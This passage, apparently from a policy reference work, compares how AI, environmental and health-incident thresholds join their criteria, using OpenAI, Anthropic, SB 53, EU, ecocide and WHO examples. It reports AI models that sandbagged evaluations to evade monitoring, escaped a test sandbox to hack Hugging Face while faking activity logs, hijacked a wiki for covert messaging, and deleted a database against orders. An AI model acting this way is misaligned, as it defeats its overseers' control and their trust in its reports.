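In December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, supplied evidence on the second alternative. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests on a simulated company network that the institute built with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

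Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Astra completed 11 runs, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both models reach Critical.

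The AISI test closely matches the second alternative, carrying out a complete attack on a hardened target. It is weaker evidence for the first because it used a simulated network rather than a real-world critical system. AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards off and nobody defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore measure what the models can do, which is what matters for a capability threshold, rather than how dangerous they are to the public with safeguards on. The results came three months after Astra's release, too late to affect that decision.

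### Why the duty to halt did not prevent the release

For a Critical model, the 2025 framework's guideline is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Development can then continue, and OpenAI may release the model if it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI has not set a numerical threshold for this.

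Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on what counts as specifying a standard. The security and monitoring requirements it introduced in August were enough on a generous reading. On a stricter reading, a standard is a general document that staff can check any model against, like the safeguards and controls for High in an appendix to the framework. The stricter reading better fits the cybersecurity entry, which refers to "safeguards and security controls standards".

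In 2025 OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. But OpenAI was still working on the rewrite more than three weeks after it released Astra.

The order of the announcements also made the duty to halt less visible. From 7 August, OpenAI said Astra might be Critical, so it could treat the full duty as not yet in force. When it confirmed the rating on 1 September, it declared the safeguards sufficient in the same post, so it never publicly rated Astra Critical while considering its protection inadequate.

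OpenAI can reply that it achieved the rule's purpose. It held back the riskiest work until better protection was in place, and says that doing so was a great burden. Halting all work would also have stopped safety and alignment research, which OpenAI moved to its new, more secure systems first. This is a good defence of what it did in August, but it doesn't explain why the company released a Critical model before publishing the standard that outsiders would need to judge the release.

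The case for release depended on several layers of protection. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made eight would have about a 50% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. The attacker would also have to avoid the automated classifiers that check for abuse, and later detection of suspicious accounts. Because an attack must get past every layer to succeed, the conjunctive requirement helps the defender, unless one technique defeats several layers at once.

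OpenAI also had to guard against the model acting on its own. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to break into off-limits systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. This could make future capability ratings unreliable, because a model that hides one skill can appear to fall below a threshold that requires several. The 2025 framework calls for overcoming such underperformance or assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's capabilities.

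OpenAI at first gave Astra's strongest cyber functions only to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged this would also prevent some legitimate defensive work by businesses and public agencies. A broad Critical threshold can therefore harm security, because defenders may have to wait for tools that would help them repair their systems.

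OpenAI released its second Critical model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the model's system card, set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The company now requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

### OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards

OpenAI has also reserved the right to require weaker safeguards if a rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It argues that such a model could make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI did, which would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. Five conditions must all hold:

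- OpenAI has rigorously confirmed what the rival did.
- OpenAI judges that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.
- It shares information to support that claim.

Joining the conditions with "and" protects the public here, as it does in SB 53's exemption for federal rules, because the clause grants a permission. If the conditions were joined with "or", OpenAI could weaken its safeguards just by announcing that it had done so.

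The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than a rival's should also stop two companies from undercutting each other in turn. If OpenAI and a competitor both have this clause, each may lower its safeguards only to a level above the other's, so the company with weaker safeguards can't use the clause. A third company with no such policy could still lead both to lower their safeguards towards its own level.

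Two of the conditions become easier to meet as the rival's safeguards get weaker. If the rival has almost none, almost any protection OpenAI keeps is stronger. And if attackers can already get dangerous help from the rival's model, they gain less from a second source, so OpenAI can more easily argue that weakening its own protection adds little risk. A minimum level of protection that didn't depend on the rival would prevent this, but OpenAI's clause doesn't include one.

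Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions through the Safety Advisory Group, which considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The five conditions do not apply to that judgement, so a rival's careless release might make OpenAI's existing safeguards look adequate without any formal relaxation or public notice. In its posts on Astra, OpenAI justified the release by the strength of its own safeguards and did not rely on a rival's conduct.

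### Anthropic's conditions for a delay

Anthropic has used joint conditions for the opposite purpose, to limit when it must slow down. The first version of its policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay release whenever its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. Version 3.0 replaced this with a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic both believed it was leading the AI race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

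Anthropic's current policy page (Anthropic, 2026) describes the policy as "a voluntary framework" and lists four amended versions since then, the latest in effect from 8 July 2026. In its August report, Anthropic lists changes to the two capability thresholds already mentioned and to how it prepares and publishes risk reports, but none to the conditions for delay.

The duty to delay applies only when Anthropic leads and the risk is significant. Suppose Anthropic leads 40% of the time, the risk is significant 30% of the time, and the two are independent. The duty then applies 12% of the time. A stronger commitment would drop the first condition, so that the duty applied whenever the risk was significant, or 30% of the time in this example. Joining the conditions with "or" would work poorly, because Anthropic would have to delay even a harmless model whenever it was ahead.

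Anthropic included it because a company that stopped alone might not make anyone safer. If a careful company paused and its competitors carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and its influence over the rest of the industry. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued similarly in February 2026 that a unilateral promise to stop made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

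The argument is strongest for dangers that any leading model would create. If three companies can each build a model that helps attackers break into hospitals, a pause by the company in third place protects few hospitals. The argument is much weaker for dangers that come from a company's own model. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and OpenAI's position in the race made no difference to Hugging Face.

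The leading condition has two further weaknesses. First, only one company can lead at a time, so even if every developer adopted the rule, at most one would have to delay at any given time. In a close race there might be no clear leader, and no company would have to delay, even though close races give companies the strongest reasons to cut corners. Second, a company that paused could lose its lead, and with it the duty to keep pausing, whether or not the danger had passed. If Anthropic paused with a three-month lead, this might happen after about three months.

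A company can do more than its conditional promise requires. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company wanted time to develop new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This test for extending the delay has one condition and does not mention competitors. However, it applies to release, while the promise in version 3.0 was about development. Eadicicco (2026) also describes a pause in general release in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

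Anthropic is also working on a rule for development itself. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company's October roadmap separates the speed of research from the question of whether a particular model is safe to release. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the danger of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. The essay also proposes principles for legislation. A legal duty on every developer would answer much of Anthropic's argument for the leading condition, because a company that slowed down would no longer lose its place to a less careful competitor, at least in countries where the law applied.

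## Gradual and dispersed harm, and what the thresholds say about actual AI incidents

Suppose an unsupervised AI model breaks into the computers of 60 hospitals over three years, in unrelated attacks that each kill one patient. Another unsupervised model breaks into a single hospital network, and 60 patients die that night. California's SB 53 covers this kind of conduct, but its threshold requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident, so only the second model's attack meets it.

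### Why the total doesn't count

If d₁ to dₙ are the deaths in each of *n* incidents, there are two ways to apply a cut-off of 50:

Single incident: the largest of d₁, …, dₙ > 50

Cumulative: d₁ + … + dₙ > 50

For the 60 separate attacks, the largest value is 1 and the sum is 60. Another 6,000 attacks of the same kind would leave the largest value at 1.

The difference also affects foreseen harm. A model with a 2% chance of killing 60 patients in one attack may pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53 if 2% is "material". A model certain to cause 60 separate deaths does not pose such a risk, although its expected death toll is 50 times higher (60 compared with 1.2).

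A requirement of immediacy excludes gradual harm in a different way. Suppose a popular tutoring system slowly makes millions of pupils worse at reading. Nobody notices for years, and better teaching could repair most of the damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would not track this risk, because the harm is neither instantaneous nor irremediable. The harm would count as remediable even if nobody would pay for the better teaching.

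A requirement that harm be irreversible has a similar effect when people repair each small failure. If a faulty AI system cuts off a region's electricity for two hours on 200 days, the region loses 400 hours of power. Engineers restore the supply every time, so no single failure meets the EU's "serious and irreversible" test for infrastructure.

An early draft of California's SB 53 had broader wording that counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. A long series of similar attacks by one model might have counted as a course of conduct. The draft also set a higher minimum of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, so the final law's threshold is easier to meet for concentrated harm but harder to meet for dispersed harm.

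A cumulative rule needs to specify the period it covers and whether it counts deaths by model or by developer. If it counts deaths per year, the 60 hospital deaths never reach the cut-off, because there are only about 20 a year. If it counts deaths per model, the total resets whenever the developer releases a new version, which may be every few months. Counting by developer over several years would avoid both problems, but the largest companies would reach the cut-off sooner simply because more people use their products.

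### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which AI could cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. A *decisive* catastrophe is abrupt, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An *accumulative* catastrophe builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken institutions, markets and public trust, until a triggering event causes a collapse. The philosopher Toby Ord counts only the decisive kind as existential, excluding "any combination of events that is bad in sum".

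Kasirzadeh's examples of smaller disruptions include manipulation, false information, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses. Researchers usually treat these as social or ethical problems, separate from existential risk. Kasirzadeh argues that they can reinforce one another until a modest shock spreads from one weakened system to the next.

This argument gives only limited support to joining criteria with "or". If every disruption in a series is too small to reach any cut-off, S ∨ W ∨ L is false for each of them, however long the series gets. "Or" helps only with disruptions that reach at least one cut-off, such as a flood of false news stories that does little harm to any one reader but covers a whole country for months.

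Adding up the harm is closer to what the argument requires, but a simple total ignores timing. Suppose a country could survive a banking failure, a disputed election or a long blackout, but not all three in the same month. The total harm might be the same if they came ten years apart, but the danger would be much smaller. A threshold for accumulative risk would therefore have to account for how fragile a society has become. Kasirzadeh suggests that setting one would take risk assessment, historical evidence, expert consensus and regular monitoring, but leaves the task to other research.

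A law like SB 53 is also hard to apply when the event that triggers a collapse, such as a storm or a financial panic, involves no AI model. An investigator who looked only at that event would find nothing for the law to cover, even if years of AI-related damage had made the collapse possible.

Kasirzadeh describes how an accumulative catastrophe could happen but does not estimate its probability. This account gives governments a good reason to monitor small harms together, but it is a weak basis for blocking a particular model, since no single model has to be responsible for much of the damage.

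### Grading loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, propose grades of harm instead of a single threshold. They classify events in which people lose control of an AI system by *severity* and *persistence*. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the system and the harmful process it has started, regardless of whether anyone can undo the damage. If a system kills thousands in an hour and engineers then switch it off easily, severity is high and persistence is low.

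| Grade | Harm | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience | Relatively easy |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible |
| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible, such as human extinction | Impossible |

Each grade requires both of its conditions to hold, so some events fit no grade. A system that kills thousands of people in an hour is too harmful to be a deviation and too easy to stop to be a bounded loss of control. A program that copies itself across the internet for years but wastes only a little electricity is too hard to stop to be a deviation, and it does too little harm to be a bounded loss of control.

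Stix and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their graph because they use the same estimate of economic cost for severity and persistence, so no scenario can score high on one and low on the other. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, 12 of them concrete enough for them to estimate a cost. They acknowledge that severity and persistence are not always equivalent, but think the two are close enough for these 12 scenarios.

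The boundary between a deviation and a bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion. This is the inflation-adjusted value of a $1 billion threshold from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least that much. The same assessment used a threshold of only $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. On the graph's logarithmic scale from 0 to 100, $1.4 billion scores 62 on both axes. The least costly of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores about 71.

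In practice, the taxonomy classifies events by cost alone. The hour-long disaster would be a bounded loss of control if it cost more than $1.4 billion, and the self-copying program would be a deviation no matter how long it lasted.

The authors do not count deviations as loss of control. One of their examples is an AI coding system that deleted a company's entire production database after being told to change nothing. They worry that calling such cases loss of control would be "crying wolf" and make people sceptical of the larger danger. But they also call loss of control a "creeping problem", since it may be hard to tell when control was lost, and accept that some deviations may be early warnings.

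### Reasons to leave dispersed harm out

Attribution is probably the best reason to exclude dispersed harm. After an explosion, investigators can examine one site and one chain of events. With 60 scattered deaths, they have to establish the cause of each, and statistics may not help. Suppose a chatbot has 20 million users, of whom about 2,000 (10 in every 100,000) would die by suicide each year without it. Chance would typically change that number by about 45 from one year to the next. If the chatbot caused 60 more deaths, the total would rise by 3%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

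Harm is even harder to measure when it is a loss of trust or skill, because there are no deaths or financial losses to count. A company can't tell whether it is below a threshold of "serious damage to public trust", and an official could use such a threshold against almost any product.

Other laws already deal with many small harms. Victims can sue over defective products or negligence, and some American states have considered separate bills on companion chatbots and mental health treatment, as ZwillGen (2025) notes. These laws work best when an identifiable victim can prove a loss. They do little about a gradual decline in public trust, because no particular person can sue over it.

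Regulators also have limited time. If an office that watches for engineered pandemics must also investigate every harmful conversation with a chatbot, it may do both jobs badly. This is a good argument for not extending emergency powers to small harms, but a less convincing one against counting those harms each year, which would take little time and might show a pattern that isn't visible in any single report.

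The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents offers one way to count small harms together. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, a breach of fundamental rights is reportable only if it significantly interferes with those rights on a large scale. The examples include credit scoring that excludes people from certain regions. Requiring large scale as well as significant interference makes the rights clause stricter, so one rejected loan would not qualify, but thousands of rejections might together count as one incident. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* points out that the draft covers only high-risk AI systems, not the separate reporting duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

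### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards turned off. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI (2026) had already disclosed that the models also got into four accounts on other services. About 700 AI agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local.

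The break-in fits badly into the taxonomy of Stix and colleagues. Its known cost is far below $1.4 billion, which would make it a deviation, but it was not easy to contain. OpenAI rebuilt the internal software service that the agents had used to reach the internet and exchange messages, but by 8 July the agents had found new ways to do both.

A California emergency official told legislators in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that only the law's clause on deceptive models might apply, and examines each of that clause's conditions.

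They were uncertain about deception when they wrote in July. Outside investigators later found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes the evidence of deception stronger. The exclusion in California's AI law covers only tests designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore describes the exclusion too broadly when it says the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

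Arnold and Llerena consider the remaining condition, increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy because the incident injured nobody and did limited financial damage. But OpenAI described the incident as a "warning shot" about loss of control, which suggests that it might meet this condition. Arnold and Llerena object to requiring all these conditions at once because officials often need a report to find out whether they hold. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the incident. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

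Some new proposals would leave the same gap. The federal AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, cites the incident as an example of the danger. But the Act requires reports only of events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, so it might not have required a report of this incident.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable, though future ones may not be. OpenAI did inform the EU's AI Office. But *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the AI Act doesn't cover testing because of its research exemption. Their argument is stronger for the research prototype that led the attack than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. The AI Office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information.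 *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presents this as the first test of how the rules will be enforced.

### The Character.AI deaths

Character.AI offers chatbots that play fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, and the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado filed a similar lawsuit in 2025. The families alleged that the chatbots had made the children emotionally dependent and failed to respond properly when they expressed suicidal thoughts. A federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

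Each death was a separate event, and even together they are far below California's threshold of more than 50. A single death is reportable if it results from loss of control, but a chatbot that talks to a user much as its developer intended is not obviously out of control, even if the conversation is harmful.

The deaths would count as serious incidents under the EU's list if the chatbots contributed to them, even indirectly. The comparison is hypothetical, since both children died in the United States before the EU's reporting duties applied. Those duties also cover only certain kinds of systems and models, which might not include companion chatbots.

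### The German wiki

In spring 2026 OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to message one another. They left about 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown any measurable harm.

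OpenAI nevertheless filed an incident report with the European Commission. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which reporting duty applied, and the Commission would not say when it received the report. The EU's Code of Practice allows five days for reporting a cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, but a takeover that harms nobody has no obvious deadline. OpenAI did not file a formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

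### Four tests applied to the three cases

The table shows this reference's own application of the four tests, not legal rulings. It ignores when laws took effect and which developers they cover. The last test uses ENMOD's cut-offs for severity and duration. ENMOD measures how widespread harm is in square kilometres, which mean little for a cyberattack or scattered deaths, so the table counts harm as widespread only if it affects many people or organisations.

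| Test | Hugging Face | Character.AI | German wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's catastrophic harm | Not met: the conduct qualifies, but the harm is too small | Not met: one death in each incident | Not met: no measurable harm |
| EU serious-incident list | Disputed | Met if the chatbots contributed to a death | Probably not met, despite OpenAI's report |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | Not met | Not met | Not met |
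| Severe and widespread and lasting | Not met: the attack took days and mainly hit one company | Not met: severe and permanent, but not widespread | Not met: neither severe nor widespread |
| Facts in dispute | Whether the agents deceived OpenAI; whether the incident showed increased catastrophic risk | Whether the chatbots caused the deaths | When OpenAI reported the takeover; whether anyone suffered harm |

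If the last test used "or" instead of "and", it would cover the Character.AI deaths because of their severity, and probably the Hugging Face break-in as a significant disruption. It might also cover the wiki, if two months is long enough to count as lasting. The disjunctive test would then cover all three cases, including one with no known victim.

Removing "single incident" from California's definition would not change any of these results, because the known deaths and losses are too small even when added together. The cases therefore provide no direct evidence about how often the single-incident requirement excludes harm that is large in total. Such harm is also less likely to be well documented, because someone has to connect the separate events before anyone can investigate them as one problem.

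## Mixed rules that fall between all and any

A mixed rule can separate cases that "all" and "any" rules treat alike. Of the three AI cases, the rule "severe, and either widespread or lasting" covers only the Character.AI deaths, and only if the chatbots contributed to them.

If each criterion is independently met in 20% of incidents, as in the earlier examples, mixed rules apply more often than "all" rules and less often than "any" rules.

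| Rule | Share of incidents covered |
|---|---|
| All three criteria | 0.8% |
| Severe, and either widespread or lasting | 7.2% |
| Any two of the three | 10.4% |
| Any one of the three | 48.8% |

### One fixed criterion, with the rest as alternatives

The rule "severe, and either widespread or lasting" has the formula S ∧ (W ∨ L). Its best-known example is a proposed definition of ecocide, an environmental crime that the International Criminal Court could prosecute in peace or war. The Stop Ecocide Foundation's *Independent Expert Panel for the Legal Definition of Ecocide* (2021), whose text was agreed by twelve lawyers, defines ecocide as "unlawful or wanton acts" by someone who knows that they are substantially likely to cause "severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment".

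The panel called this a mid-point between the two treaties of the 1970s. It thought ENMOD's "or" set the threshold too low, because damage that isn't severe should never count as ecocide. It thought the "and" in Additional Protocol I set the threshold too high, because severe harm could be long-term without being widespread, or widespread without being long-term. The burning of Kuwait's oil wells would pass the panel's harm test on severity and extent, so nobody would need to forecast the damage decades ahead. The harmless smell would fail the test because it isn't severe.

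The panel also rewrote the criteria, which may matter as much as the new joining words. Damage is "widespread" if it extends beyond a limited area, crosses a national border, or affects a whole ecosystem, a whole species or a large number of people. The panel rejected a minimum area because it would exclude an act that harmed thousands of people in one city. Poisoning the town's water, which ENMOD's cut-off excludes, might be widespread under this definition if enough people drank it. Damage is "long-term" if it is irreversible or nature can't repair it within a reasonable time, though a prosecutor would not have to wait for that time to pass.

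When only one criterion is mandatory, cases depend mostly on that criterion. In the earlier example, a company facing an "all" rule could escape 60% of the time by disputing duration alone. Under the panel's formula, it would have to defeat both duration and extent, which happens 6% of the time, so it would do better to dispute severity, which works 10% of the time. The panel left it somewhat unclear how severe the harm must be. In its commentary, it accepts ENMOD's "serious or significant" harm as sufficient, but its definition requires "very serious" changes, disruption or harm. Damage that is mild in each place but covers a continent for 50 years is also a difficult case, because the answer depends on whether a court judges severity place by place or in total.

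The harm test is only half of the definition. Let K mean that the person knows of the substantial likelihood, U that the act is unlawful and R that it is wanton:

K ∧ (U ∨ R) ∧ S ∧ (W ∨ L)

"Wanton" means reckless disregard for damage that would be clearly excessive compared with the expected social and economic benefits. The panel added this test because housing and transport projects can cause severe and lasting damage and still be legitimate. Gillett, in *Human, all too human*, objects that it allows human benefits to outweigh severe damage to nature, which undermines the reason for creating the crime. Suppose a government licenses a dam that permanently floods 800 square kilometres of forest and supplies power to ten million people. If no law forbids the dam, a prosecutor has to show that the damage was clearly excessive, which is hard when so many people benefit. If the builder had broken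 an environmental law, the prosecutor could rely on "unlawful" without weighing the benefits.

Lawyers have also criticized the definition as too easy to satisfy or too uncertain. Opinio Juris' *Skeptical Thoughts on the Proposed Crime of “Ecocide” (That Isn’t)* (2021) points out that the Rome Statute normally requires a person to be aware that the result is virtually certain. The definition requires only awareness of a "substantial likelihood", which is closer to recklessness. The panel chose this standard deliberately, because it thought the usual one would exclude too much when the harm threshold was already high. A commenter on the ICC Forum calls the whole definition unworkable as criminal law, since "wanton", "severe", "widespread" and "long-term" all lack objective boundaries. That objection is strong, because the panel removed the numbers that made ENMOD's criteria rigid, and a person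 deciding whether to go ahead with a project has to guess what a court will consider a reasonable time.

PINA's *Pacific islands submit court proposal for recognition of ecocide as a crime* (2024) reports that Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed ecocide as a new ICC crime in September 2024. It was still a proposal in early December 2026, when the court's legislative body, the Assembly of States Parties, was holding its annual session in The Hague. The session was due to end on 7 December, according to the ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026). Some countries have acted without waiting for the court, and national laws need not copy the panel's formula. Stop Ecocide International's *Breaking News* page reports that Belgium's ecocide law took effect on 1 September 2026 and that Croatia's government sent a similar offence to parliament two weeks later.

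### A set number of criteria

The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among nearly all countries, require a government to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of events that might become an international health emergency. Annex 2 of the Regulations, WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, asks four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
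2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

Two yes answers are enough. Smallpox, wild polio, SARS and new subtypes of human influenza require notice whatever the answers. If each x is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and D means that the disease is on the list, the rule is:

D ∨ (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≥ 2)

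Suppose an unknown virus kills a dozen hospital workers in one city. The event meets two of the four criteria, because it is serious and unusual, so the government has to report it at once. If all four were required, the government would not have to report it until there were also signs that the virus might spread abroad and that other countries might close their borders. A rule that required only one would also cover a malaria season that is serious but no worse than usual, so governments would have to report it to WHO every year. If each criterion is independently met 20% of the time, 18.1% of events meet at least two, compared with 0.16% that meet all four and 59% that meet at least one.

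Two studies tested how well the rule works. Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues sent ten invented events to the national offices responsible for notification (*Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*). Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues applied the rule to past disease events, using only what people knew at the time (*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, 2012).

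| | Haustein and colleagues | Edelstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 10 invented | 175 real |
| Who applied the rule | 142 national offices | One investigator |
| Who set the right answers | Seven experts using the same rule | Three experts with hindsight |
| Important events flagged | Typically 4 out of 5 | 44 out of 46 |
| Other events flagged by mistake | Typically 2 out of 4 | 80 out of 129 |

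The rule misses few emergencies but raises many false alarms. Edelstein and colleagues consider this the right trade-off, because missing an international emergency would be much worse than checking some harmless events. They add that the false alarms could become a problem if governments used the rule more often.

Officials agreed much more about the obvious cases. Between 76% and 91% of offices gave the same answer on the six events that most of them wanted to report, but on the other four the majority was only 54% to 60%. Haustein and colleagues also found that 64% of offices broke the two-yes rule at least once, by reporting an event with fewer than two yes answers or by not reporting one with at least two. Breaking the rule seems to have helped. If the offices had reported every event with at least two yes answers, they would typically have left only one of the four unimportant events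 unreported instead of two, and would not have reported significantly more of the important ones.

Vague criteria explain much of the over-reporting. In the study of real events, the investigator's answer matched the experts' later view 96% of the time on travel and trade restrictions and 81% on international spread, but only 58% on whether the event was unusual and 50% on whether it was serious. In a survey reported in *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012), half of the offices said numerical thresholds for particular diseases would make the criteria easier to use.

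In a 2021 survey, *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, 76% of offices that had ever notified WHO said they based the decision mostly or completely on Annex 2. But reports can be late even when the rule is good. In the same survey, 40% of offices needed clearance from two or three people or departments before they could notify WHO, although the deadline is 24 hours. More than a quarter worried that early contact with WHO would attract unnecessary media attention.

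Counting also gives every criterion equal weight, so a likely trade restriction counts as much as a thousand deaths. An event that is extreme in one way can fall short of the threshold, such as an epidemic that kills 10,000 people but recurs every year and stays in one country. The four listed diseases are a sensible fix, since a single case of smallpox needs no second criterion, but a list can include only dangers that somebody has already recognised. Another weakness is that some criteria tend to be met together. A government that fears a disease will spread has a reason to close its border, so one fact can satisfy two criteria.

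### Questions in sequence

WHO prints Annex 2 as a flowchart, but the order of the questions makes no difference to the result. Order matters more in a design by Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, which sorts AI incidents into those that need international coordination ("escalate"), those that call for shared information or support ("alert") and those that need no international response ("discard"). An assessor works through eight steps:

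1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does an existing exclusion apply, such as one for military uses?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. Is the harm of a recognised kind, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
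6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

Let A mean that AI was a cause, X that an exclusion applies, I that step 3 is met, V that the harm is severe and B that it crosses borders. The main rule for escalation is then:

A ∧ ¬X ∧ (I ∨ (V ∧ B))

The theft of a model's weights escalates before anyone is hurt, whereas under an "all" rule it would not escalate until the damage was done. An AI-caused poisoning that killed 400 people in one town would pass an "any" rule on severity, but it would not escalate by this route because it didn't cross a border. That is reasonable for a system meant to decide when countries must act together, but it would be strange for a national regulator. The role of irreversibility is less clear. Gomez and colleagues call it an independent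 dimension and check whether people can contain the harm, regain control, and restore both the technical systems and society to its earlier state. But in their summary of the three outcomes, they don't assign one to irreversible harm on its own.

Of the ten incidents on which the framework was tested, five were escalated, two led to an alert and three were discarded. It worked well for sudden, severe events with an obvious link to AI, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. The discards show the danger of asking questions in order, because an early "no" ends the assessment even when it means "not yet known". An alleged plot to use the poison ricin, for example, was discarded because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. If a serious incident has to pass four questions, and officials answer each correctly 90% of the time, it reaches the end only 66% of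 the time (0.9⁴).

Severity caused a different difficulty in two cases. Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour, and about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Both cases scored level 3 in several categories of harm and level 4 in none, and the framework has no way to add the categories up. Gomez and colleagues nevertheless record both as escalated, because step 4 grouped the individual harms into one large incident. The level 3 scores are hard to reconcile with escalation unless the assessors looked beyond the written scale when they judged the group as a whole. Another assessor might have kept to the scale and escalated neither case.

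The sequence also fails when harm is continuous. If a chatbot affects users in every country every week, the answer to the question about borders is always yes. Gomez and colleagues propose watching for abnormal changes instead, as banks do with fraud losses. A regulator would set a normal level and act when harm rose above it. This would help with the gradual harms that a single-incident rule misses, but a high level of harm that stayed constant from the start would look normal.

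### The highest score or a weighted total

Yes-or-no criteria discard a lot of information, because 51 deaths and 50,000 deaths both count as "yes". Scores keep some of that information. Britain's national risk register describes a reasonable worst case for each danger. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* page explains that officials score each kind of impact from 0 to 5 and combine the scores into one. They use the same impact criteria for every scenario, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

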